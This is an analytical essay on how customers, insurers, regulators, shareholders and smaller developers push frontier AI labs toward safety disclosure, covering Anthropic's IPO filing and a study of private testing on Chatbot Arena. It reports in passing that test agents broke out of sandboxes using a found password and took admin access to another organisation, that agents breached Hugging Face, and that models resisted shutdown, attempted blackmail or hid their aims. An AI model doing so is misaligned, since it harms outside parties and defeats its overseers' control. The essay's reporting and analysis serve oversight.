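Suppose a bank wants its staff to use a lab's model to answer questions about loans. The bank's security team first sends the lab a questionnaire, asking where it will store the bank's data, who can read the data, whether the lab will train on it and how soon the lab would report a breach. The large labs answer such questions so often that they keep a set of documents ready, including an independent accountant's report on the lab's security controls, which a customer can read after agreeing to keep it confidential.

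The bank's lawyers turn the lab's most important answers into contract terms, because the bank can sue over a broken term more easily than over an answer that has gone out of date. The contract may require the lab to report incidents within a set time, give notice before it withdraws a model, or allow an inspection.

The bank can also ask for technical documentation and test the model on questions it already knows the answers to. It needs only ordinary access for this and can repeat the test whenever the lab updates the model. Finally, the bank can build its software so that it could switch to another lab's model. That costs more, but it lets the bank compare two suppliers and makes a threat to leave believable.

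In April 2025 Patrick Opet, head of information security at JPMorgan Chase, published an open letter to the bank's suppliers. He complained that software companies put new features ahead of security, and that so many firms now relied on the same few suppliers that one failure could spread widely. He wanted continuous evidence that security controls worked, instead of the annual compliance check many suppliers offered, and he thought AI agents were adding to the danger. But he was writing about breaches and outages that could hurt the bank, and did not ask for information on whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

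Banks in the European Union also have legal backing under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. If a technology supplier supports a critical function, its contract must let the bank, an auditor the bank appoints and the bank's regulator inspect the supplier. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors also named 19 suppliers that they would oversee directly, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft but not Anthropic or OpenAI. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon for a critical function can therefore inspect Amazon, but Anthropic, a separate company, trained the model.

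### What customers have obtained

Customers have had the most success pressing labs on problems that affected them directly. In March 2023, after criticism from developers, OpenAI stopped training on data that businesses sent through its API unless they opted in. In August 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. In September, Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of three bugs in the systems that run its models. One bug sent 16% of the requests for one model to the wrong servers in its worst hour. Anthropic admitted that its own tests had missed the decline users reported.

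Data protection still affects sales. Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz listed data-retention issues with the company's Fable model among the likely reasons, along with several unpopular models and a strong new one from OpenAI. Price matters too. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating".

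Customers have obtained nothing comparable on catastrophic risk. A purchasing department can check a promise about data storage, and colleagues will complain to it if the model gives bad answers, but it has no way to judge a claim about biological weapons. It also has little reason to pay for information about a danger that everyone shares.

AI agents make the separation less clean, because an agent that breaks into a computer system is unreliable and may also be a sign of something worse. A customer could reasonably ask a lab to list every case in the past year in which one of its agents gained access it should not have had, but the answer might mislead. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic found break-ins by its own agents months after they happened, and only when it searched its records following OpenAI's announcement.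 If a customer had asked in June, Anthropic could have answered "none" in good faith. A better question is how the lab looks for such cases and when it last did so.

### The US government as a customer

The American government buys on a scale that few companies can match, and since December 2025 it has had standard rules for buying language models. The White House budget office, OMB, set these rules in memorandum M-26-04 to carry out an executive order against "woke AI", which Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) summarises. Agencies may buy only models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and they had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. In May, the Department of Energy (2026) explained the memorandum in guidance on its own purchasing.

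OMB described two levels of documentation, according to ExecutiveGov. Agencies must ask every vendor for the first and may ask for the second:

| Level | What the agency requests |
|---|---|
| Minimum | Acceptable use policy; model, system or data cards; resources for users; a way for users to send feedback |
| Enhanced | Information on the main training run and the training that follows it, evaluations of the model, controls for business customers, and changes made by third parties |

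The frontier labs already publish most of the items on the first list, so agencies learn little from it that the public could not. They could learn more from the second list, particularly from the evaluations. But OMB wants these documents as evidence of truthfulness and neutrality, so the memorandum gives agencies no particular reason to ask about weapons or loss of control. OMB also told agencies not to demand sensitive technical data such as model weights.

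Federal agencies often buy models through resellers, which makes it harder to get information about them, as it does for banks. OMB conceded that in such cases the information available depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate, as quoted in Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025). The government has the market power to make developers cooperate, for example by refusing to buy through any reseller that cannot produce the documents. Brundage and his co-authors want it to go further and make audits a condition of purchase, with the strictest requirements in fields such as health and defence.

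A powerful customer may also want less caution from a lab. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, because the company would not permit every lawful use of its models. Anthropic objected in particular to mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

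This is the most forceful use of purchasing power against a frontier lab so far, and the government used it to oppose limits that Anthropic had set for ethical reasons. Anthropic kept the limits, and its revenue continued to grow quickly. A lab that can withstand losing the federal government's business could probably also withstand losing a company that wants a better system card.

### What EU law gives to firms that build on a model

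In the EU, some customers have a right to information whether or not they can bargain for it. Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that intend to build those models into their own AI systems. It must be good enough for the companies to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act. This requirement has applied since August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

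An annex to the EU AI Act lists the minimum information that a model's provider must give companies building on the model. It includes the model's intended tasks, its architecture and number of parameters, its size limits for input and output, the tools needed to connect it to other software, and the type and origin of its training data. Evaluation results, such as how the model responded when testers asked for help with a weapon, are not on the list. Providers of the most capable models must describe their evaluations and adversarial tests (attempts to make the model misbehave), but they owe that description only to regulators, on request.

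Companies can get somewhat more under the EU's voluntary code of practice, whose signatories promise to answer a customer's request for further information within 14 days if the customer needs it for the same purposes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which does not contain this promise.

Article 89(2) lets these downstream companies complain to the Commission's AI Office that a model provider has broken the Act. The complaint must give the provider's point of contact, the facts, the provisions involved and the company's reasons for thinking the provider broke them. The company can add evidence it gathered itself, so a small firm with good logs could get a regulator to investigate a problem the firm could not investigate alone.

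The right is weaker than it sounds. It belongs only to companies that build AI systems, not to those that just use a finished product. The AI Office has no deadline for dealing with a complaint. It also has no duty to publish complaints, so a lab's other customers may never hear of them. The article also does not prevent the lab from ending its contract with the company that complained.

### Why most customers have little leverage

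Labs have cut customers off before. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the direct access to its Claude models that it had given Windsurf, a maker of coding software. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that his company had received less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf bought what capacity it could from other suppliers of the same models.

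Anthropic had an understandable commercial motive unrelated to safety. But any firm whose product runs on Claude could see how quickly it might lose access. Such a firm will think hard before publicly accusing Anthropic of hiding something.

Business customers can switch AI vendors, but this is not very common. In a 2025 Menlo Ventures survey of technical leaders, 11% had switched vendors in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same vendor. The survey is old for this market, and Menlo is an interested party because it invests in Anthropic.

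Anthropic's own figures suggest that its customers were still staying in 2026. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900%. This measure compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year ago, counting those who left as paying nothing. If ten customers each paid $1 million, four left and the other six now pay $15 million each, retention is 900%. A lab could therefore lose many of its customers without much harm if the others spent more, and the threat of any one customer leaving means little.

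A few very large customers are an exception. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, two businesses account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and most observers think they are SpaceX and Microsoft. Anthropic would notice if either left. But SpaceX owns xAI and Microsoft has its own models, so neither has much interest in being the first to demand openness that its own models would then have to meet.

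Confidentiality weakens customers as a group. A good answer to a bank's questionnaire satisfies the bank, but nobody else learns anything and the lab's reputation for secrecy doesn't change. Confidential answers are easy for the lab to give, so it readily gives them to the most persistent customers, who then have no reason to complain in public. Hirschman worried that a firm's most demanding customers would leave. Here they stay, but the effect on everyone else is much the same.

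Buyers could counter this by asking together. If twenty banks agreed on the same ten safety questions and published only which labs had answered, the public could see which labs had not, and the answers would stay confidential. The banks might need to take some care to comply with competition law, but industries already use shared questionnaires for ordinary security.

### Insurers

An insurer has a better reason than a customer to ask about rare disasters, because it may have to pay for one. It also has experts in judging risk, and it can charge a careless client more. Miles Brundage expects insurers to play a large part in making audits normal. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, he suggests that insurers covering companies against business interruption could require independent evaluations of any AI those companies rely on,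 or that insurers covering labs directly could require the labs to be audited. The AI Underwriting Company, which would profit from either, has given money to his audit institute.

So far, many insurers have preferred to avoid AI risks. In late 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to sell policies that exclude liabilities connected with AI. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, produced exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. An insurer that excludes AI liabilities has little reason to ask a lab for proof of safety.

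The alternative is to cover AI losses only for clients that pass an audit. In 2025 the AI Underwriting Company published a standard for such audits of AI agents, called AIUC-1. Its six parts cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. The last part includes measures to stop an agent from helping with cyberattacks or catastrophic weapons, so the standard covers more than a bank's questionnaire does. An auditor checks a company's agent against the standard, and the result helps an insurer decide whether to cover the agent and at what price.

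However, the companies that seek this certificate mostly sell agents built on another company's model. The auditor examines what they have added, such as filters and limits on what the agent may do, and learns little about how the lab trained the underlying model. The standard puts pressure on frontier labs only if the certified companies pass the auditor's questions on to them.

Both approaches lack data. Suppose an insurer has sold 200 one-year policies on AI agents, each for up to $50 million, and has paid no claims. The yearly chance of a full loss on each policy could be close to zero, or it could be 1.5%, since 200 independent policies would then still have about a 5% chance of producing no claims. Before expenses, the fair price of a policy could therefore be anything from almost nothing to $750,000. An auditor can tell the insurer which clients have good safeguards, but until there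 are losses to study, nobody knows how much a good safeguard should reduce the price.

The calculation also assumes that the 200 clients fail independently. If they all use the same lab's model, one bad update could bring claims from all of them in the same week, totaling $10 billion. A year without claims is then closer to one piece of evidence than to 200. An insurer can survive a large loss at a single client much more easily than modest losses at thousands of clients at once, which is one of the main reasons insurers are nervous about AI.

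Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers have had no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic risk, and that independent, licensed verifiers could give them one. Freedman has a stake in this proposal because he runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed verifiers. Verification would not supply the missing record of losses, but it could let insurers distinguish labs with working safeguards from labs without them, which they mostly cannot do today.

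The labs do not depend on insurance as a small company might. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the true figure was much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. By the end of September 2026 Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. It can therefore pay for ordinary accidents itself, and an insurer has little leverage over it when demanding an audit as a condition of cover.

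A catastrophe is too large for anyone to insure. Anthropic has told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, may have the "capacity or expertise" to cover one, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Insurance therefore works best for losses that are too big for a client to absorb but small enough for an insurer to pay. Most downstream firms' potential losses fall in that range, while most frontier labs' exceed it. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments refuse to buy from frontier companies without explicit cover for AI risks. A lab that wanted a government contract would then need an insurer's approval, even if it didn't need the money.

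### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a description of its business and risks with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Investors who buy the shares can sue if the document misstates something important or omits something they needed to know. Before a lab goes public, it faces no comparable threat from shareholders over its blog posts and system cards. Anthropic's filing is therefore one of the few documents about its safety that outsiders could punish it for getting wrong.

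Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its IPO filing on 1 June 2026 and made the filing public on 26 October. It added missing figures on 2 November, and its shares began trading on 19 November. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the draft Reuters obtained in September had about 80 pages of risks and 48 describing the business. SpaceX had used about 38 pages for its risks. In the public version, Anthropic's risk section had grown to about 94 pages.

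Much of this repeated what Anthropic had said before. Its warning that models might resist shutdown or attempt blackmail, for example, goes back to tests it described in a system card in May 2025. The table covers the points where the filing might have added something and compares it with what was already public.

| Subject | Already public | In the filing |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during tests | Three incidents, reported on 30 July | Four models reached outside systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours |
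| Delays to training | Anthropic had paused some training by September | It had also delayed the main training run of a new flagship model by more than a month, to guard against theft |
| Tests of alignment | Models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believed | Models have become better at hiding their aims, so the ability to measure alignment "may decline" |
| Spending on safety | About 6% of research computing in one week in July | No amount in the draft that Reuters saw |

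The delay is the clearest new information in the filing. Reuters also described the break-ins as previously undisclosed, in a story NDTV carried as *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, but they closely resemble the incidents Anthropic had reported in July. In both accounts, a mistake involving an outside partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. The filing adds that in one case, a model given an impossible task found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system, changed settings there and reached somebody's personal data. Anthropic did not name the organisation.

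Some of the more revealing passages concern Anthropic's reliance on its own models. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the research meant to catch it. CBS News adds that models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them properly. METR had been raising related questions for a year, but investors could now read the same concern in Anthropic's own words, in a document its lawyers had checked.

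Readers disagreed over how candid this was. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Mowshowitz thought the company had played down the danger. He said it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated alignment mostly as a routine problem and tried to sound like a normal company. He also pointed to its claim that it would lose to rivals unless its models could help build better models. METR was investigating that same process as a possible danger, while Anthropic was presenting it to investors as the core of its business plan.

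I find nothing inconsistent in the two readings.

Risk sections list things that could happen, and a long list protects the company because shareholders who lose money will find it hard to argue that nobody warned them. Anthropic could therefore give many warnings but few measurements. An investor who read the whole filing would learn that the company might fail to detect a misaligned model, but not how likely that was.

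The SEC's process pushes in the same direction. Its staff review each draft privately and, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, may ask a company to support its claims or say more about its risks. Their letters to Anthropic were not public when it listed, so outsiders could only compare the drafts. The Legal 500 attributes several edits to the staff, and those it describes concern business figures. For example, Anthropic replaced its projected yearly revenue per employee with a figure based on past revenue.

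The SEC has strict rules on financial disclosure. Anthropic's table of contractual commitments was blank in every version of its filing up to 26 October, and the November amendment filled it in with a total of $895.4 billion. Anthropic also had to add its third-quarter accounts, because the June figures would soon have been too old under SEC rules. No rule sets a format or an expiry date for safety information, so Anthropic faced no comparable requirement to disclose its spending on safety.

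### What shareholders can do

Shareholders in a listed lab can normally use both of Hirschman's options, either voting and complaining or selling their shares. Anthropic's public shareholders have little influence by voting or complaining. Its seven founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes, and a trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The columnist Michael Hiltzik concluded in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that public shareholders would have no voice in how the company is run.

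This arrangement has an advantage for safety, because shareholders who want faster releases cannot outvote the founders. But a pension fund that wanted outside audits could only ask for them, not force Anthropic to agree.

Investors can still sell their shares, and a falling share price would matter to a company that pays its staff partly in shares and will need more money for computing. Early evidence suggests investors are not worried about safety. Anthropic's shares sold for $83 and opened at $111.50 on 19 November, a day after a public statement called the company unsafe.

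Investors did not punish caution, either. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next frontier model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). This may be the delay that Anthropic had mentioned in the October filing. The shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's trading is thin evidence, and investors may have liked something else in the announcement, but the rise does weaken the argument that a listed lab cannot slow down without its share price suffering, at least for a delay of six weeks.

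Before Anthropic's listing, analysts had mostly asked about matters other than safety. PitchBook (2026) began its June research with the gaps in what investors knew about the company, starting with its profit margins and the make-up of its revenue. But in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes advised investors to look for disclosures about serious safety incidents, governance and testing. He saw the danger as an operational risk that grows as agents gain access to real systems and would hurt investors through lawsuits, regulation and lost trust. Business customers have similar concerns, and neither set of concerns covers the full harm a disaster could do to other people. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, so a disaster that kills a million people would cost them no more than a bankruptcy.

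Listed companies must also publish accounts every quarter and disclose certain serious events within days. Since 2023 these events have included cybersecurity incidents, but the SEC's definition covers harm to the company's own systems and data. It would not obviously cover an agent breaking into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Other disclosure duties depend on whether an event would matter to a reasonable investor, and a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue could decide that a break-in costing its victim a few million dollars would not.

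Google, Meta and xAI already belong to listed companies. On 8 June, OpenAI submitted a confidential draft filing to go public, a week after Anthropic. If both go public, all five frontier labs will be subject to SEC disclosure rules. OpenAI will then have to describe the Hugging Face breach to investors, who can sue if the description is misleading.

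## Smaller developers: setting an example and exposing rivals

Frontier labs want money from customers, insurers and shareholders. Smaller AI developers compete with the labs, so they have little to offer or withhold. But because they train models themselves, they know which facts a developer could publish and how it can make a model look better than it is. They can press the labs by publishing more than the labs do, or by exposing a practice that favours the leading labs.

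### Ai2 and full release

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit, trains a family of language models called Olmo. Many developers let anyone download a model's weights, but Ai2 also publishes what it used to make them. With Olmo 3, released in November 2025, it published the training data, code and logs, along with copies of the model saved partway through training, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post from the Olmo team. Ai2 (2025) put the data at 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words).

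These records help outsiders find out why a model behaves as it does. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* describes how a doctoral student, Glenn Matlin, and a co-author traced Olmo's ability to reason about social situations back to its training data. Writing full of dialogue and personal relationships had an outsized influence. Safety researchers would like to trace dangerous behaviour in the same way, but nobody outside OpenAI has the training records needed to do so for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

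In November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models with saved copies from throughout their training, so researchers can go back to an early copy and train it differently. In September 2026 the Abu Dhabi research institute IFM also released six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters, along with their data and methods. Its founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that he wanted to show policymakers that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive" (Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*).

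Full release differs from openness about safety. Training data can help explain a model's behaviour, but a developer can publish all of it without testing whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

### Safety frameworks below the frontier

Smaller developers have also published safety frameworks, but larger ones did so first. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists both large and small firms among them, including Cohere, G42 and Naver.

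Magic, an American start-up that builds coding models, and Naver, a South Korean internet company, published their safety frameworks in mid-2024. Most of the rest came out in February 2025, around the next summit, held in Paris. These included frameworks from Meta, Cohere and the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, and a draft from xAI. Magic and Naver were about half a year ahead of Meta and xAI, both frontier labs.

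In December 2025 METR checked all twelve published frameworks for nine common elements. All twelve included safeguards on released models, some form of accountability and a plan for updating the policy. The table shows the other six elements for the four smaller developers, with xAI for comparison.

| Element | Magic | Naver | G42 | Cohere | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
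| Security for model weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting release | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Timing or frequency of tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Total out of nine | 7 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 6 |

By METR's count, G42's policy has as many elements as those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Magic's has more than xAI's. This suggests that a firm can write a fairly complete policy without a frontier lab's resources. But METR counted only whether an element was present, so a vague promise counted as much as a precise one. Magic, for example, described the dangers it was worried about and promised to develop detailed tests for them later.

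Cohere's framework deals mainly with risks that matter to the businesses that buy its models, such as malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. It concentrates less on catastrophes, so a frontier lab would learn little from it about managing the risk of biological weapons.

### Whether the labs copied anything

There is no clear case of a frontier lab copying a disclosure practice from a smaller developer. Influence on safety frameworks mostly ran from Anthropic and METR to everyone else. Meta and xAI published their frameworks after Magic and Naver did, but they had already promised in Seoul to publish them, so they needed no example. METR noticed that Magic and xAI, unlike most other companies, both rely heavily on benchmark scores. Magic did so first, so xAI may have copied it, but xAI could easily have had the same idea independently.

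The labs have not followed Ai2's example on training data, as their low scores for it in the Transparency Index show. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, but not the training data. By then Chinese developers were attracting many users with free models, so competition probably explains the release better than a wish to match Ai2's openness.

If norms spread among peers, as Finnemore and Sikkink argued, it is unsurprising that the frontier labs have not followed Ai2, whose peers are universities and research institutes. Ai2's *Olmo 3* names Stanford's Marin and Switzerland's Apertus as other fully open models. The frontier labs compare themselves mainly with each other, and none of them has released a fully open model.

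### Small models with little to protect

Frontier labs have two good answers to Ai2's example. The first is that Ai2's models are less dangerous. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and runs on modest hardware, whereas some frontier models can break into real companies' servers. Publishing everything needed to rebuild such a model would help criminals as well as researchers. The leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI support open models in general, but Amodei warned in a blog post that people could misuse them for cyber or biological attacks, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*.

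Like the worry about free-riding, this is a better reason for withholding methods than for withholding results. Smaller developers would do better to set an example by publishing results, such as how often their monitoring failed or how many versions of a test they ran, because the leading labs can't as easily claim that disclosing these is dangerous.

The labs can also answer that Ai2 has little to lose from openness, because it is a nonprofit with no sales for a rival to take by copying its methods. In the disclosure inequality, C is small for Ai2 and large for a frontier lab. Copyright widens the difference, because a company with billions in revenue is a more attractive target for a lawsuit over its training data.

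Smaller commercial firms can answer this better than Ai2 can. Arcee AI, a Silicon Valley start-up, bet much of its remaining cash on training a model in late 2025, then let anyone download it, even though it was one of the company's most valuable assets. But Arcee markets itself as an American alternative to cheap Chinese models, so giving away the weights is part of its business plan. It has also been less open than Ai2.

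Ai2 replies that "openness and performance can advance together". It trained its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for another 21 days, and the model's score rose by more than 5 points on one mathematics benchmark and more than 20 on a test of following instructions. This shows that publishing everything did not stop the model from improving, but not that a company selling the model could afford to publish everything too.

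argmin's *Open and Shut*, a sympathetic commentary, points out another complication. Ai2 used Qwen, a model whose training data is not public, to generate some of its mathematics data, and for more complex reasoning it used material from OpenAI's GPT-4. Even the most open models therefore depend partly on closed ones. A lab could complain that Ai2 is publishing recipes that rely on research other companies paid for.

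### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Smaller developers that set an example rely on the labs to change voluntarily. Researchers from Cohere tried exposing rivals instead and got a faster response, though mostly from a leaderboard's operators rather than from the labs.

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models that began in 2023. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns these "battles" into scores. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their battles, and one that leads by 10 points should win about 51%. LMArena, the company behind the ranking, is now called Arena.

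The ranking measures which answers people like, so it is not direct evidence about safety. But a lab that tests many versions in private and publishes only the best score is disclosing selectively, as Milgrom's salesman did, and it could do the same with a safety test.

The investigation began after Cohere submitted a model called Aya Expanse in October 2024 and noticed that the site showed it to voters much less often than the big companies' models. Cohere asked the organisers why and learned that some companies were testing several versions privately. In December the organisers published a policy promising consistent treatment, but the researchers kept seeing differences.

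*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) then analysed about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the private versions, the researchers collected 5,800 battles from the site and recorded the anonymous models' answers about their identity. They found 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, one from the start-up Reka and none from academic labs.

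The developers did not have to publish these scores, so they could publish only the best. If a lab submits several equally good versions of a model, their scores will still differ by luck, because different people vote on each. If the scores have a standard deviation of σ points, the best of two will on average beat the true score by about 0.56σ, the best of 10 by 1.54σ and the best of 27 by 2.0σ.

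Singh and colleagues checked this on the site by submitting the same Cohere model twice. The two copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other companies' models ranked between them. They also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between.

Developers receive the questions that people put to their models on Arena, and can train on them. Singh and colleagues' other main finding was that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all this data, while 41 fully open models together received 8.9%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's final training from nothing to 70%, and its win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They also found that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired.

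### How the leaderboard answered

Arena accepted some recommendations but disputed much of the evidence. It replied that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. It added that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues counted four for Cohere on the main leaderboard and said they had submitted these for their experiments.

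Arena's defence of its policy was weaker. In the same reply, it promised to state explicitly in future that every developer could test multiple versions, which suggests the existing policy had not made this clear.

Arena was right, though, to object to the size of the claimed advantage. Singh and colleagues wrote in one place that testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. Both figures came from simulations, and Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points. The two copies of the same model had margins of error of around 20 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10 from luck alone, so testing 27 identical versions would raise the best score by roughly 20 points. Arena's own estimate was 11 points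 after 50 tests, shrinking towards zero as new people voted.

Even 20 points can matter on a crowded leaderboard, where four models ranked between Cohere's two copies. When the versions really differ, choosing the best one gives an advantage that new votes do not remove. Arena considers this good because it helps developers find their best model, but the version that voters like best may not be the best at anything else. Meta had entered a special version of Llama 4 tuned to please people, and the ordinary version did much worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

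Most of the disagreement over data came from different definitions of "open". Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's battles, not 8.8%, but Singh and colleagues' 8.8% covered only models with public data and code. Adding their 29.7% for models with only public weights brings the total to about 39%, close to Arena's figure.

### What the exposure changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the leaderboard's later rules, mainly those that Arena (2026) published in April.

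| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Rejected. Since September 2025 a "preliminary" label has marked the scores of privately tested models until enough new votes arrive |
| Limit the number of private versions, for example to three at once | Rejected. The rules now state that every developer may test several |
| Retire equal shares of closed, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
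| Show models to voters more fairly | Partly adopted. Public models typically have an equal chance of appearing, but new and leading ones may appear more often |
| List all retired models | Adopted from June 2025 |

The changes took time, and in September 2025 LMArena (2025) was still showing higher-scoring models more often. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the company began reweighting battles in July so that models that appear often do not distort the scores. In mid-2025 LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* committed the company to sharing all the votes behind the public ranking, but by September it mentioned sharing only a portion of the company's data.

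The paper deserves much of the credit for the label and the list, because Arena promised both in its reply. It deserves less for the general tightening of the rules. On 8 April, three weeks before the paper came out, Arena had already promised to update its policies because of Meta's special version of Llama 4 (statement quoted in Willison, 2025).

The leaderboard accepted changes that made its work clearer and refused those that would have forced labs to reveal poor scores. It had a commercial reason to do so, because offending the largest developers would cost it money. LMArena (2026) reported in January that it earned its revenue by selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses, that it worked with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and that investors had valued it at $1.7 billion.

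Private testing could soon matter more for safety. In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents on failures such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely reporting that a task is finished. If labs can test versions privately there too and choose which to publish, readers will not know how many less reliable ones a lab tried first.

### Criticism from a competitor

Cohere stood to gain if people trusted the leaderboard less. BetaKit pointed out that its Command A model ranked 19th at the time. According to The Logic, Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst had previously said that the test did not show whether a model suited Cohere's business customers. Cohere lists him among the study's contributors. One of the paper's authors works at Ai2, another developer the study found to be at a disadvantage.

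The researchers' best reply is that they disclosed this in their paper, which lists the models Cohere had submitted and explains how the company's experience led to the study. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and other universities also co-wrote the paper, which later appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research division, told BetaKit that it had been "an uncomfortable paper to write".

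A competitor's involvement was also useful. Cohere noticed the problem because it had a model on the site, and it could submit the same model twice because the model was its own. A neutral academic would have had trouble doing either.

Readers should therefore trust a critic with a stake in the outcome about as far as they can check its claims. Anyone can count the public battles again, and Arena could compare the private versions with its own records. The simulated 100-point gain depended on the researchers' assumptions. It was the most damaging number but also one of the least reliable, and a smaller claim would have been easier to defend.

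People with less at stake have since found other faults in model rankings. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes a study by researchers at MIT and IBM, who changed which model came first by removing two of 57,477 votes. The old and new leaders were both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, so the swap made little practical difference. IBM trains models too, but this criticism doesn't obviously favour anyone.

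### Open weights without safety tests

Some smaller developers have weakened their case for openness by publishing models but little about safety. If one of them asked OpenAI for its biological weapons tests, OpenAI could reasonably ask to see theirs. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists companies that signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework by December 2025. They include Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax, 01.AI and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute, all of which have released models that anyone can download. METR's list of published frameworks also has none from IBM, another signatory, even though IBM came first in the Transparency Index.

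Open-weight developers can reply that outsiders don't need their permission to test the models, as METR's work on DeepSeek and Qwen showed. But such tests usually come after release, when the developer can no longer withdraw the weights. Outsiders also cannot see which dangers the developer knew about before releasing the model.

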